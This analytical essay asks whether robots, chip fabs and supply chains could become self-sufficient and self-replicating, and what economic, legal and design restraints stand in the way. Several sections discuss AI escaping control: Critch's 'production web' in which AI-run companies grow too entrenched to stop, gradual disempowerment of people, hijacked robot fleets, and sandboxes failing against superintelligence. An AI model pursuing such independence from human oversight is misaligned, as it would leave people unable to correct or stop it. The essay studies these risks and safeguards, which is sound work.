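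A repair robot can still bring the broken server back into use sooner. The time it takes to pay for itself is

payback time = *C* / (*N* × (*L* + *hV*) − *M*)

where *C* is the price of the robots, *N* the number of repairs they complete in a year, *L* the labour saved on each repair, *h* the number of hours by which each repair finishes sooner, *V* the hourly value of the idle equipment, and *M* the yearly cost of maintaining the robots.

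Suppose the robots for one Abilene building cost $3 million, plus $400,000 a year to maintain. They complete 6,000 repairs a year, each of which saves an hour of a technician's time and finishes three hours sooner. The robots would take 60 years to pay for themselves through saved wages alone. If we also count the reduced downtime, they pay for themselves in a little over three years if each fault idles one server, or in less than five months if each fault idles a 72-GPU rack.

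Mistakes can easily cancel these gains. If one repair in twenty disturbs a cable and stops a neighbouring rack for ten hours, the operator loses $1.3 million a year, which is more than the robots save when each fault idles only a server. An operator would therefore want a failure rate far below the one in six that Microsoft's robot had when reseating transceivers.

Faster repair is also worth much less than faster construction. At $6 per GPU-hour, opening the building a month early would bring in about $219 million. The robots would take about 28 years to save that much, even if every fault idled a whole rack. Rents would fall if many more buildings opened early, but while chips are scarce, developers would gain much more from producing hardware faster than from repairing it faster.

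### Where people cannot easily go

Developers have often found ways to avoid repair even where a technician's visit is dangerous or impossible, which is where the case for automatic repair should be strongest.

In the February 2026 interview *Elon Musk*, Patel asked how SpaceX would service GPUs in orbital data centres. Musk, who runs SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, replied that new chips could run on the ground until the faulty ones had failed, and that the rest would be reliable enough not to need servicing. Patel objected that energy is only 10 to 15 per cent of a data centre's cost, so cheap sunlight might not make up for GPUs that nobody can repair. If 5 per cent of the working GPUs fail each year, an orbital data centre loses about 12 per cent of the computing it could otherwise have done over five years. Free energy would barely cover that loss, even before launch costs. Musk's case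 therefore depends on his other claim, that companies won't be able to get enough electricity on Earth at any price.

Self-repair becomes more attractive the farther a machine is from Earth. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) consider probes so far away that a signal takes years to arrive. The simplest might carry a 3D printer and a stock of raw material, make their own spare parts and recycle the old ones. More capable probes could build copies of themselves to explore more stars. Hein and Baxter class maintenance as a current or near-term use of AI in space, and self-replication as a mid- to far-term one.

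A company that wanted only cheap industry on the Moon might end up with the same design as one that wanted its machines to be independent. Metzger and colleagues cite a 1980s estimate that an orbiting colony would need more than 10,000 people to be economic, and a later argument that growing food for workers would take too much energy. Their design avoids both problems by replacing the workers with robots, and it makes everything locally because launching imports is expensive.

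Actual spending is much more modest. In 2022 NASA awarded the construction company ICON $57 million to develop ways of building with lunar soil, and in 2023 it awarded Blue Origin $35 million to work on making solar cells from that soil. Neither contract was for a factory that copies itself. NASA also spent years developing OSAM-1, a robotic spacecraft meant to refuel a satellite that wasn't designed for refuelling. It cancelled the mission in 2024, when the expected cost had reached about $2 billion, partly because the industry was moving away from refuelling such satellites.

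Oil companies have a similar problem on the seabed, where each repair may need a ship and crew. In 2019 the Norwegian company Equinor gave the Italian contractor Saipem a ten-year contract, worth about €40 million, for underwater drones at its Njord field. One of them can stay on the seabed for months, recharging at a dock and doing inspections and light work. This means fewer ship voyages, but people still service the drone when it comes up.

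Nuclear clean-up has far more funding. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2024 that cleaning up the Sellafield site could cost £136 billion and last until 2125. Only a small part of that money is spent on robots. They inspect and dismantle areas too radioactive for people, and staff outside can repair or replace the robots.

Yamakawa lists military use among the reasons people might design an AI to preserve itself, along with space exploration, running infrastructure and long service in homes. Recent military programmes have relied more on disposable machines. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, planned to spend about $1 billion over two years on thousands of cheap drones. Despite the programme's name, the drones don't copy themselves, and human workers make them in ordinary factories. DARPA has built a ship called Defiant that has no room for a crew. It is designed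 to tolerate equipment failures so that it can stay at sea for long periods before people repair it in port.

These programmes take people out of dangerous places but still rely on them in factories and ports. That makes sense as long as new machines can be sent out or old ones brought back. A developer would need to repair and manufacture machines on site only when neither was possible, or when transport cost more than a local factory.

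### Announcements and hardware

On 2 February 2026, an X user asked whether self-replicating probes would begin with Musk's plans for space. Musk replied the next day that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would be the first von Neumann machine and could start a civilisation "by itself on any viable planet", as quoted on Finviz. In another post, reported by Teslarati, he called Optimus the biggest Tesla product ever.

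Two weeks earlier, Musk had warned that early production would be slow (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*). Electrek notes that Musk had promised 10,000 Optimus robots for 2025 and admitted in January 2026 that none was doing useful work. Tesla's target was then only to start production, with no set number of robots. A robot that could build a civilisation would have to master every stage of the supply chain, so the remark about such a robot describes a distant hope.

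Musk told Patel that SpaceX and Tesla were each working towards making 100 gigawatts of solar cells a year from raw materials. Gas turbines were sold out through 2030 because only three companies cast their blades and vanes, so Musk expected SpaceX and Tesla to make those parts too. He also proposed the TeraFab, a giant chip plant that would start with machines from existing toolmakers and then modify them to work faster. He wanted an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon to launch more than about a terawatt of AI a year. The launcher would make little sense unless factories there also built the satellites.

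In each case Musk wants to remove a bottleneck, and he describes his general method as finding whatever limits speed and tackling it. None of these plans requires a factory without staff, but together they would put the production of solar cells, turbine parts, chips, robots and rockets under one owner, who could then automate all of it without waiting for suppliers.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, imagined people making the first million humanoid robots in the usual way. Those robots would then run the whole supply chain, from mining to driving trucks, and build more robots, chip factories and data centres. Altman expected the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity once data-centre production was automated.

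Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that by October 2026 Altman was calling self-replicating data centres "within grasp". AI would control robots that ran chip factories, made turbines or solar panels, and built data centres. The stated purpose was "a lot of really cheap compute". In the same interview, Altman said that sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers test AI, work only "to a point" against systems far smarter than people. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) describes this as an unsolved safety problem. An AI that ran factories and power plants could hardly be kept in a sandbox.

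OpenAI is at an early stage of building hardware. It plans to show a humanoid prototype in 2027 and to use the robots first in factories and data centres, according to the Israeli news site ynet (Ginzburg, 2026). *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026) reports that Altman considers the robot's "brain" harder to make than its body.

| Announced aim | What existed when it was announced |
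|---|---|
| Optimus builds a civilisation by itself | Prototypes, none doing useful work in January 2026 |
| SpaceX and Tesla each make 100 gigawatts of solar cells a year | Production that Musk said was expanding |
| TeraFab makes chips on a vast scale | A proposal |
| A launcher on the Moon sends AI into space | A proposal; NASA separately funds small projects with lunar soil |
| OpenAI's robots build data centres that build more | A humanoid programme, with a prototype due in 2027 |

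Yamakawa notes that anyone who regards AI systems as humanity's successors, or as pioneers in space, might deliberately help them sustain themselves. The AI researcher Richard Sutton has argued publicly that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and shouldn't resist it. Such views could influence what a few developers build, but cheaper computing attracts far more money.

### Do chip factories lack workers?

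In her conversation with Lee, Cotra predicts a race to automate chipmaking because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee questions whether human labor is what limits production. If it isn't, replacing workers would save only their wages.

Wages are a small part of the cost of a chip factory. In 2024 TSMC planned to spend $65 billion on three fabs in Arizona, with about 6,000 staff. At $150,000 each, the staff would cost $0.9 billion a year. The buildings and equipment would cost $6.5 billion a year if spread over ten years. Replacing every worker would save about 12 per cent of the two costs combined, before paying for any robots.

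In Cotra and Lee, Cotra says the main gain would come from building more fabs, though she also expects each fab to run somewhat faster. Lee accepts that more fabs would be profitable. Suppose a new fab will earn $10 billion a year and employ 2,000 people. Opening it six months early would bring in $5 billion, enough to cover its wages for nearly 17 years. If automation can shorten construction, companies have a strong reason to race to automate it.

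Collier, the moderator, thinks a shortage of trained workers would make it hard for the United States to expand chipmaking. Some evidence supports this. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it brought in workers from Taiwan. Local building unions disputed the explanation and accused TSMC of using it to justify hiring cheaper foreign labour. That year, SIA and Oxford Economics forecast that American chip companies would create 115,000 jobs by 2030 and might fail to fill 67,000 of them. SIA lobbies for public money for training, so it has a reason to emphasise the shortage.

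These shortages don't necessarily call for robots. Only about 26,000 of the 67,000 unfilled jobs were for technicians. The rest were for engineers and computer scientists, and software could take over some of their work sooner than a robot could install a lithography machine. Lee suspects the real obstacle is transferring tacit knowledge to America and finding people who have it and will work night shifts. TSMC's decision to bring in experienced Taiwanese staff fits that view.

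Lee also expects fabs to have automated most routine work already, and modern fabs largely have. Vehicles on ceiling tracks carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software determines where each box goes next. Samsung reportedly aims to run fabs without staff by 2030. That would require automating repairs and the handling of unusual faults, the jobs Lee expects to remain.

Other shortages aren't caused by a lack of workers. According to Constantin, Altman told his interviewer, Stripe co-founder John Collison, that memory makers hesitate to expand even when prices are high because they remember nearly going bankrupt after building too many factories. Robots might reduce that caution indirectly by speeding up construction, since a company that can build a plant in two years doesn't have to guess demand five years ahead. Collison also suggested that permits and parts delay data centres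 more than labour does. Altman answered that robots could make more of the parts, but only "over a long period of time".

The evidence supports Lee on the daily running of existing fabs, where replacing the remaining people would save little. Cotra's argument is stronger when applied to building new fabs and installing and repairing their equipment, because delays there cost far more than wages. She expects AI companies to take over the work of suppliers that are slow to automate, as Musk proposes to do with turbine blades. She also thinks factories already run by older AI systems could switch quickly to better ones.

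### Independence one step at a time

If many companies automate their own work for such reasons, the whole supply chain might eventually run without people. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021).

In Critch's story, companies adopt AI assistants that help managers make more profitable decisions. The assistants gradually take over the work of managers, and eventually of chief executives. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster, so they win business from the others. Companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Critch calls this group of companies a "production web", and it can run without input from other companies.

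Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or appeasing them. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the web of companies is too well defended, and too closely tied to people's basic needs, to be stopped. It keeps producing, and uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Each company in the story is only trying to keep up with its competitors, and nobody sets out to free machines from human supply chains.

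*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to government and culture. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture spreads through human minds. If AI does this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and a government that taxes AI companies needs its citizens' support less. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their people.

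Workers would lose the power to win concessions by striking if machines could do their jobs. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers stopped work at ports on the East and Gulf coasts, and within three days they had won a 62 per cent pay rise over six years. The strike wouldn't have closed the ports if machines had been able to load the ships.

### Steps that nobody pays to automate

If a supply chain is automated piecemeal, it can run without people only once every necessary step is automated. Globaia's atlas divides the chain behind AI into 109 stages. If each stage had an independent 95 per cent chance of running without people, the chance that all 109 would do so would be only about 0.4 per cent.

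The steps most likely to still need people are small and far upstream in the supply chain. For example, a workshop that makes valves for chemical plants might employ eight people at $60,000 a year each. A custom robot line that cost $5 million and saved $480,000 a year would take more than ten years to pay for itself. The owner would have no reason to buy it, and chipmakers would have no reason to care who or what makes the valves as long as they arrive.

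A general-purpose robot would change that calculation. If each robot rented for $30,000 a year and could do a worker's job without a special production line, the owner would halve the wage bill. Cotra expects automation to reach obscure steps this way. If so, the 109 chances wouldn't be independent of one another, because one successful robot design could make hundreds of neglected jobs worth automating within a few years. If robots stay specialised, or people remain cheaper for odd jobs, piecemeal automation could stop just short of making machines independent of human supply chains.

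Bottlenecks attract attention even in obscure industries. Few people had thought about casting turbine blades until data centres needed more turbines than the three companies could supply. A production step that causes no delays, though, may keep its human workers for decades. A war or an epidemic might suddenly force its owner to automate it, but the profit motive alone doesn't guarantee that every step will be ready in time.

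### Can the owners still stop the chain?

The production web would have owners, who could presumably tell the machines to stop. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in reply to Critch that the scenario depends on AI systems failing to do what their owners want. If each company's AI served its shareholders, it would warn them of the danger and help them avoid it. In that case, a supply chain that could run without people would still serve its owners.

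Competition makes it costly for one owner to act alone. If a chip company closes its automated fab because its board is uneasy, customers buy from a competitor and the supply chain keeps running without it. A government can stop all the companies in its territory at once. In 2020 governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks because of Covid-19, despite the enormous cost. They exempted food, electricity and telecommunications because people couldn't live without them. If the same automated companies supplied these necessities, officials could still order a shutdown, but carrying it out might cause famine.

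Whether people can stop the chain therefore depends on when they try. While technicians and drivers still do essential jobs, they can stop it by refusing to work, and owners can switch off a plant without endangering a city. Once machines do those jobs, the owners' power depends on whether the machines obey and whether society can manage without them. A government that wanted to keep a shutdown possible would need farms, power stations and transport that could run without the automated companies, and it would have to pay for them even while the automated versions were cheaper.

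## Why would developers leave these abilities out?

A company that wants more robots can buy them from a factory that builds nothing else. The factory doesn't need to copy itself, and the robots don't need to repair themselves, as long as someone sells machinery and spare parts. Developers also have commercial and safety reasons to avoid building machines that need no outside help.

### The price of making everything

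A machine that made all its own parts would need tools for every part, and most of those tools would be idle most of the time. For example, a robot might have 1,000 kinds of part, each requiring its own $200,000 machine that can supply 10,000 robots a year. A self-contained plant that builds only 100 robots a year would still need all 1,000 machines, at a cost of $200 million, and would use each one 1 per cent of the time. If the machines last ten years, they would add $200,000 to the cost of each robot. Specialised factories that kept the same machines busy by selling to many robot makers would add only $2,000.

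Makers of desktop 3D printers faced a similar choice. The founders of the Dutch company Ultimaker began by running workshops where people built RepRap printers, which could print many of their own parts. For their own model, they gave up on a printer that could print itself, as *The Maker Movement Unmade* recounts, and used a laser-cut frame instead. A printer can take hours to make a part that an injection-moulding machine produces in under a minute.

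Even where copying is useful, it may be useful only at the start. Hall calculates how long simple machines should copy themselves before they switch to building something else. Measured in the time one machine takes to copy itself, the whole job takes

*T* = *k* + (*S* / *s*) / 2^*k*

where *k* is the number of doublings, *S* the size of the job and *s* the size of one machine. The total is shortest when the machines' combined size reaches about 69 per cent of the size of the job. Hall applies this to the hypothetical molecular arm that copies itself in 28 hours, and to a factory 200,000 times its size. A single arm would need more than 600 years to build the factory. If the arms first double 17 times, which takes about 20 days, the resulting 131,072 arms can finish it in another 42 hours. The factory consists of specialised production lines that work far faster than the arms, so its owner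 would have no reason to let the arms copy themselves again.

K. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of building things molecule by molecule, made a related argument about safety. In 1986 he coined the name "grey goo" for tiny machines that escape and turn the living world into copies of themselves. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (Chris Phoenix and Drexler, 2004) argues that even very advanced manufacturing doesn't need such machines. A free-standing replicator has to find its own materials, collect its own energy and carry its own instructions, while a factory can have all of these delivered. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) argues that systems that don't copy themselves are simpler and more efficient, so nobody has an incentive to do the difficult engineering a runaway replicator would require. He proposes a stationary desktop factory instead.

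This argument is about incentives, and Drexler accepts that physical law doesn't forbid runaway replicators. Someone who wanted a weapon would have different incentives from a manufacturer. Drexler thinks the main danger is what people choose to do with such technology amid economic and strategic competition.

The argument also doesn't rule out factories that build other factories. A passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that a chip plant cannot make another chip plant, and that each new generation of plant costs more. A plant built with the same methods it uses to make its goods could be as cheap as those goods. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to want an industry whose factories build one another, even though they also have a reason to avoid self-contained robots. If machines did all the work in such an industry, it could be self-sufficient.

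### The last 1 per cent of the work

In Cotra and Lee, Lee makes a similar case about labour, arguing that for most tasks a simple robot that can do 90 per cent of the job is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than a humanoid. The simple robot doesn't need to walk if somebody puts a box of parts next to it. Lee expects companies to bolt robots to the factory floor, pay people to load and repair them, and expand this arrangement. Even when machines do 99 per cent of the work, it may be cheapest to hire a person for the rest.

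Imagine a factory that used to employ 100 people at $50,000 a year each. Specialised machines now do 99 per cent of the work, and one remaining worker clears jams, carries boxes and deals with surprises. A general-purpose robot that could do these jobs costs $120,000, lasts three years and needs $25,000 of maintenance a year. Its yearly cost is

$120,000 / 3 + $25,000 = $65,000

The factory saves $15,000 a year by keeping the worker. The owner also has little reason to look for something better, since the earlier automation cut the wage bill by $4.95 million and even a free robot could cut it by only another $50,000. But fairly small changes would reverse the decision:

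| Change | Robot, per year | People, per year | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $65,000 | $50,000 | Person |
| The robot's price halves | $45,000 | $50,000 | Robot |
| The robot lasts five years | $49,000 | $50,000 | Robot, barely |
| The wage rises to $70,000 | $65,000 | $70,000 | Robot |
| Someone must be present day and night, which takes five people and wears out a robot in a year | $145,000 | $250,000 | Robot |
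| The robot's price halves, but its mistakes stop the line for 20 hours a year at $2,000 an hour | $85,000 | $50,000 | Person |

Reliability is a bigger obstacle than price today. Unitree launched its G1 humanoid at $16,000 in 2024, well below the price in the example, but a factory couldn't rely on it to handle every surprise. If software made cheap humanoids reliable enough for odd jobs, the advantage of keeping a person could disappear within a few years. Lee accepts that if companies can use humanoids for a growing share of jobs, that share could reach 100 per cent after a decade or so.

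People who had lost other jobs might compete for the remaining ones and keep wages low. But if the economy grew quickly, companies would eventually run short of people for the last 1 per cent, and rising wages would give them a reason to automate it. Lee's argument is therefore strongest when growth is slow and workers are plentiful.

### Who earns from repairs?

Many manufacturers, such as ASML, earn a large part of their revenue from machines they have already sold. Jet-engine makers often sell engines at a low margin and profit from selling parts and servicing for decades afterward.

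A robot maker in the same position might earn $5,000 on each sale, then $3,000 a year for eight years on parts and service. If its robots could make their own spare parts, it would lose $24,000 of its $29,000 profit on each robot. It could try to recover the money by charging more for each robot, and buyers might agree, because they would save on parts and lose less time to breakdowns. But a maker that controls repairs also keeps its customers coming back. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the tractor maker Deere, alleging that it withheld its full repair software from farmers and so steered them to its dealers. Deere denied breaking the law.

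The incentive reverses when customers pay the manufacturer for use. Under Rolls-Royce's "power by the hour" contracts, airlines pay for each hour an engine flies, and Rolls-Royce bears much of the cost of keeping it running. A company that rented out robots this way would profit from self-repair. A company that built robots for its own factories and data centres, as OpenAI plans to do, would also profit, because it would have no spare-part revenue to lose.

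### Products that compete with their seller

A product that copies itself creates a bigger problem, because every buyer can become a competitor. Seed companies have long faced this problem. The American company Monsanto sold soybean seed modified to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, and each plant yields dozens of beans with the same trait. At 30 beans per plant, a farmer who bought one seed and replanted every harvest would have 27,000 beans after three seasons.

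Monsanto therefore licensed farmers to grow a single crop and forbade them to save seed for replanting. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, followed these terms for his first crop each year but wanted cheaper seed for a riskier second one. He bought ordinary soybeans from a grain elevator, which normally sells them for food or animal feed, and planted them. He then sprayed the field with glyphosate, which killed the plants without Monsanto's resistance trait, and saved seed from the survivors. He grew eight crops this way before Monsanto sued.

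Bowman relied on the rule that a patent holder loses control of an item once somebody has legally bought it. He argued that planting is how people use seeds. In *Bowman v. Monsanto Co.* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument and upheld damages of $84,456. A buyer may use or resell a patented item but may not make new ones. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a patent meant to last 20 years would protect its owner for "only one transaction". Bowman also argued that the soybeans had copied themselves. The Court rejected this "blame-the-bean defense", as it called it, because he had chosen when to plant, spray and harvest.

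The same reasoning would probably apply to someone who bought a patented robot and ordered it to build another. But the U.S. Supreme Court limited its decision to Bowman's situation and left open what should happen when a product copies itself outside the buyer's control, or when copying is a necessary but incidental step in using it. If an AI system told a robot to build copies of itself without asking the robot's owner, that might count as copying outside the buyer's control.

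Companies can also build the restriction into the product. In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and the cotton-seed company Delta and Pine Land patented a way to make plants produce sterile seed. The plant is given three extra genes, and before selling the seed, the company treats it with a compound that switches on one of them and starts a chain of genetic changes. The plant grows normally, but just before its own seeds mature, another of the added genes stops them from making a protein they need to germinate. Farmers can sell the harvest but can't replant it. The company can still multiply its own stock, because untreated seed has fertile offspring.

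USDA argued that companies would invest more in improving crops if farmers had to buy seed every year. Maize breeders already have protection against seed saving, because most maize is hybrid and seed saved from it grows into uneven plants with lower yields. The sterile seeds would also have helped stop engineered genes from spreading into wild plants.

Critics called the technology "Terminator" and warned that poor farmers would depend on seed companies for every harvest. India banned it in 1998, as *Farmer-suicide in India* notes. Monsanto publicly promised never to sell sterile seeds, according to Discover's *Terminator Genes*. Delta and Pine Land kept working on it, but no company brought it to market. *Transgene Bioconfinement* attributes this partly to opposition from people who wanted growers to be able to save seed. *A bumpy road ahead for genetic biocontainment* suggests that the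 controversy may also have discouraged companies from using similar methods for safety. A robot company that advertised a limit on copying as a safety feature could meet the same suspicion if the limit also protected its sales.

The seed cases show that a company can profit from a self-copying product if contracts and courts restrain its customers. Adrian Bowyer, who invented the RepRap printer, instead gave its design away. His company, RepRapPro, stopped trading in January 2016, though it had no debts. In an announcement quoted in *Stopping While They Are Ahead?*, the company explained that the market for cheap printers had become too crowded for a small specialist to grow.

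Other firms stopped sharing their designs. The American company MakerBot started with open designs but moved to a closed licence, according to Make:'s *Why is Open Source Hardware Not Working for 3D Printers?* In 2025 the Czech manufacturer Josef Prusa, long a champion of open designs, declared open-hardware desktop 3D printing dead and blamed Chinese subsidies and patent rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Open hardware desktop 3D printing is dead'*. Prusa competes with the Chinese companies, so his account isn't neutral. But MakerBot and Prusa suffered mainly from rival manufacturers, and hardly at all from customers printing more printers. A self-copying product threatens its seller only if making a copy costs the buyer less than ordering one from a factory.

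### Copying only on instruction

In von Neumann's scheme, each self-replicating machine carries a description of itself. Developers who want the speed of self-replication can keep control of it by leaving that description out. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a broadcast architecture in which the machine has no computer or memory. A controller elsewhere sends it instructions one at a time, each causing a small movement, until it has assembled a second machine of the same kind. Both machines then follow the next broadcast, so after ten rounds there are 1,024 machines. The controller can stop the copying by ending the broadcast, or send different instructions to have all the machines make something useful.

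In 2000 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, published voluntary guidelines that combine this design with other safeguards. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that, under these guidelines, artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could make the machines depend on broadcasts, on an artificial fuel or on imported "vitamins" that don't exist in nature. They could also set a date for each machine to stop working, and encrypt any instructions it carries so that a copying error would scramble them. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines, want governments to prohibit replicators that aren't inherently safe.

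With these safeguards, machines can replicate without becoming autonomous, but people stay in control only if they are the ones sending the instructions. An AI system could control a million robots that had no memory or judgement of their own. Even if none of the robots could work without the AI's signal, the AI and its robots together might not need people. Imported parts likewise give people control only as long as people make them.

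Remote control is also slower and less flexible than an on-site controller, though the delay hardly matters on Earth, where companies already operate most industrial equipment over networks. The bigger drawback is the number of people it requires. If each of 1,000 robots needs a person's decision once an hour, and each decision takes three minutes, 50 people have to be on duty at all times. A competitor could save their wages by letting an AI make the decisions, and the broadcast design would work just as well.

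### Robots that can do less

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) examines what could happen if someone seized control of a large number of robots. Vermeer and colleagues are most worried about robots that move around easily, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run an artificial general intelligence. A single software update might make millions of these robots serve an enemy or an AI that had escaped control.

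Vermeer and colleagues advise designers to favour specialised robots and give each only the abilities its job requires. A robot that never has to pick things up shouldn't have hands, and a robot with a simple task shouldn't carry a powerful computer. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. They also suggest that governments could ban certain combinations of abilities, such as weapons on generally capable civilian robots, and could ban fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials.

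They are mainly concerned with hijacked robots, but some of their proposals would also slow the move to self-sufficiency. For example, a ban on general-purpose humanoids in certain industries would preserve the odd jobs that Lee expects people to keep. They also warn that trained people might be scarce after an attack on infrastructure if robots had taken over most repairs. But specialisation alone gives much weaker protection against self-sufficiency, because a mine, a steelworks and a robot factory could each use machines that do only one job and still need no people.

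The features that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, and Vermeer and colleagues find few if any ways to restrict combinations of abilities without hurting competitiveness. Governments would first have to agree that a ban was necessary. Inspectors would then have to check huge numbers of robots, and companies could design products that met the wording of the ban while defeating its purpose. Vermeer and colleagues also urge the United States to protect its robot makers from Chinese dominance, which would be harder if it alone forbade them to sell their most capable products.

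### What current rules cover

Most rules and policies that mention self-replication are about software. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to the most capable general-purpose AI models. It lists the ability to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment" as a possible source of risk, and companies that sign it must assess the risk of losing control of a model. It lists the ability to control physical systems separately and has no provision on machines that build machines. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

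AI companies' policies have given software copying a fairly low priority. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) notes that Anthropic listed autonomous replication among the abilities that might need a threshold in future. OpenAI's policy treated it as one of the lower-priority areas, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025). *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that US Congressman Ro Khanna planned a bill in September 2026 to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Self-improving AI makes itself more capable, which it could do without copying itself.

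Congress came closer to addressing hardware in 2003, when the House passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a study of whether self-replicating molecular machines needed safety standards. The final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible for manufacturing, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

| Rule or policy | Status | Software copying | Physical replication |
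|---|---|---|---|
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Companies must consider it | Not covered |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Company policy | Possible future threshold | Not covered |
| OpenAI's 2025 policy | Company policy | Lower-priority area | Not covered |
| Khanna's proposed ban | Planned bill | Concerns self-improvement | Not its subject |
| Foresight guidelines | Voluntary | Not their subject | Molecular machines |
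| US nanotechnology law of 2003 | Binding | Not its subject | One study of self-assembly |

None of these would stop a company from opening a factory where robots built more robots and ran the supply chain behind them. The factory would have to meet ordinary safety, pollution and planning rules, and officials could delay it on those grounds. But those rules deal with possible harm to workers and neighbours, and they don't set a minimum for how many people the factory needs.

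### War and distance

Commercial restraints depend on a company being able to trade, hire people and rely on the courts. War can disrupt all three. A country that loses access to foreign suppliers may pay heavily to make things itself, as Russia did when it replaced the foreign parts in its MC-21 airliner. Governments can also set patents aside. In 1917 the United States pushed its aircraft makers, which had been fighting over patents, into an agreement that let them use one another's inventions.

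Military need can also weaken safety rules. Vermeer and colleagues want to ban some robots for civilians but would let the armed forces use them. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia. Remote control can also become a weakness in battle. Jamming in Ukraine has led both sides to use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable or guide themselves for the last part of the flight. An army whose repair robots stopped working whenever they lost their radio link would have a strong reason to put the controller on board.

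| Restraint | Against commercial rivals | In war | With no people nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying from specialised factories | Holds for single machines | Weakens if trade stops | Fails if deliveries cost more than local production |
| Hiring people for the last 1 per cent | Holds until capable robots cost less | Weakens as workers become scarce | Fails |
| Protecting sales and repair income | Fails if makers rent out or use their own machines | Governments can override it | Matters little |
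| Copying by remote control | Holds, but an AI may replace the human controllers | Vulnerable to jamming | Works where signals are quick enough |
| Limits on robots' abilities | Hard to keep unless rivals accept them too | Armed forces may be exempt | Hard to inspect |

Distance affects Lee's argument most. In 2019 NASA's inspector general estimated that a seat on SpaceX's capsule to the International Space Station would cost about $55 million. A factory worker who costs $50,000 a year on Earth would be far more expensive in orbit or on the Moon, so a company could spend millions on a robot to do the last 1 per cent of the work there.

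Humans on Earth could control machines over long distances. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech* includes a proposal to broadcast designs from Earth to self-replicating machines throughout the solar system. Sending a question from Mars and getting an answer from Earth takes about 6 to 45 minutes. If a factory on Mars needed human help 200 times while copying itself, and each exchange took half an hour, it would wait about four days in total, which is a small delay for a copy that takes a year to build. At the nearest star, an exchange would take more than eight years, so the machines would have to make their own decisions.

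Governments could refuse to license a space launch unless the machines needed instructions from people on Earth. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty obliges governments to authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space, though it has no rule on self-replication. They would have to check the design before launch, because inspectors couldn't easily visit the machines afterwards.
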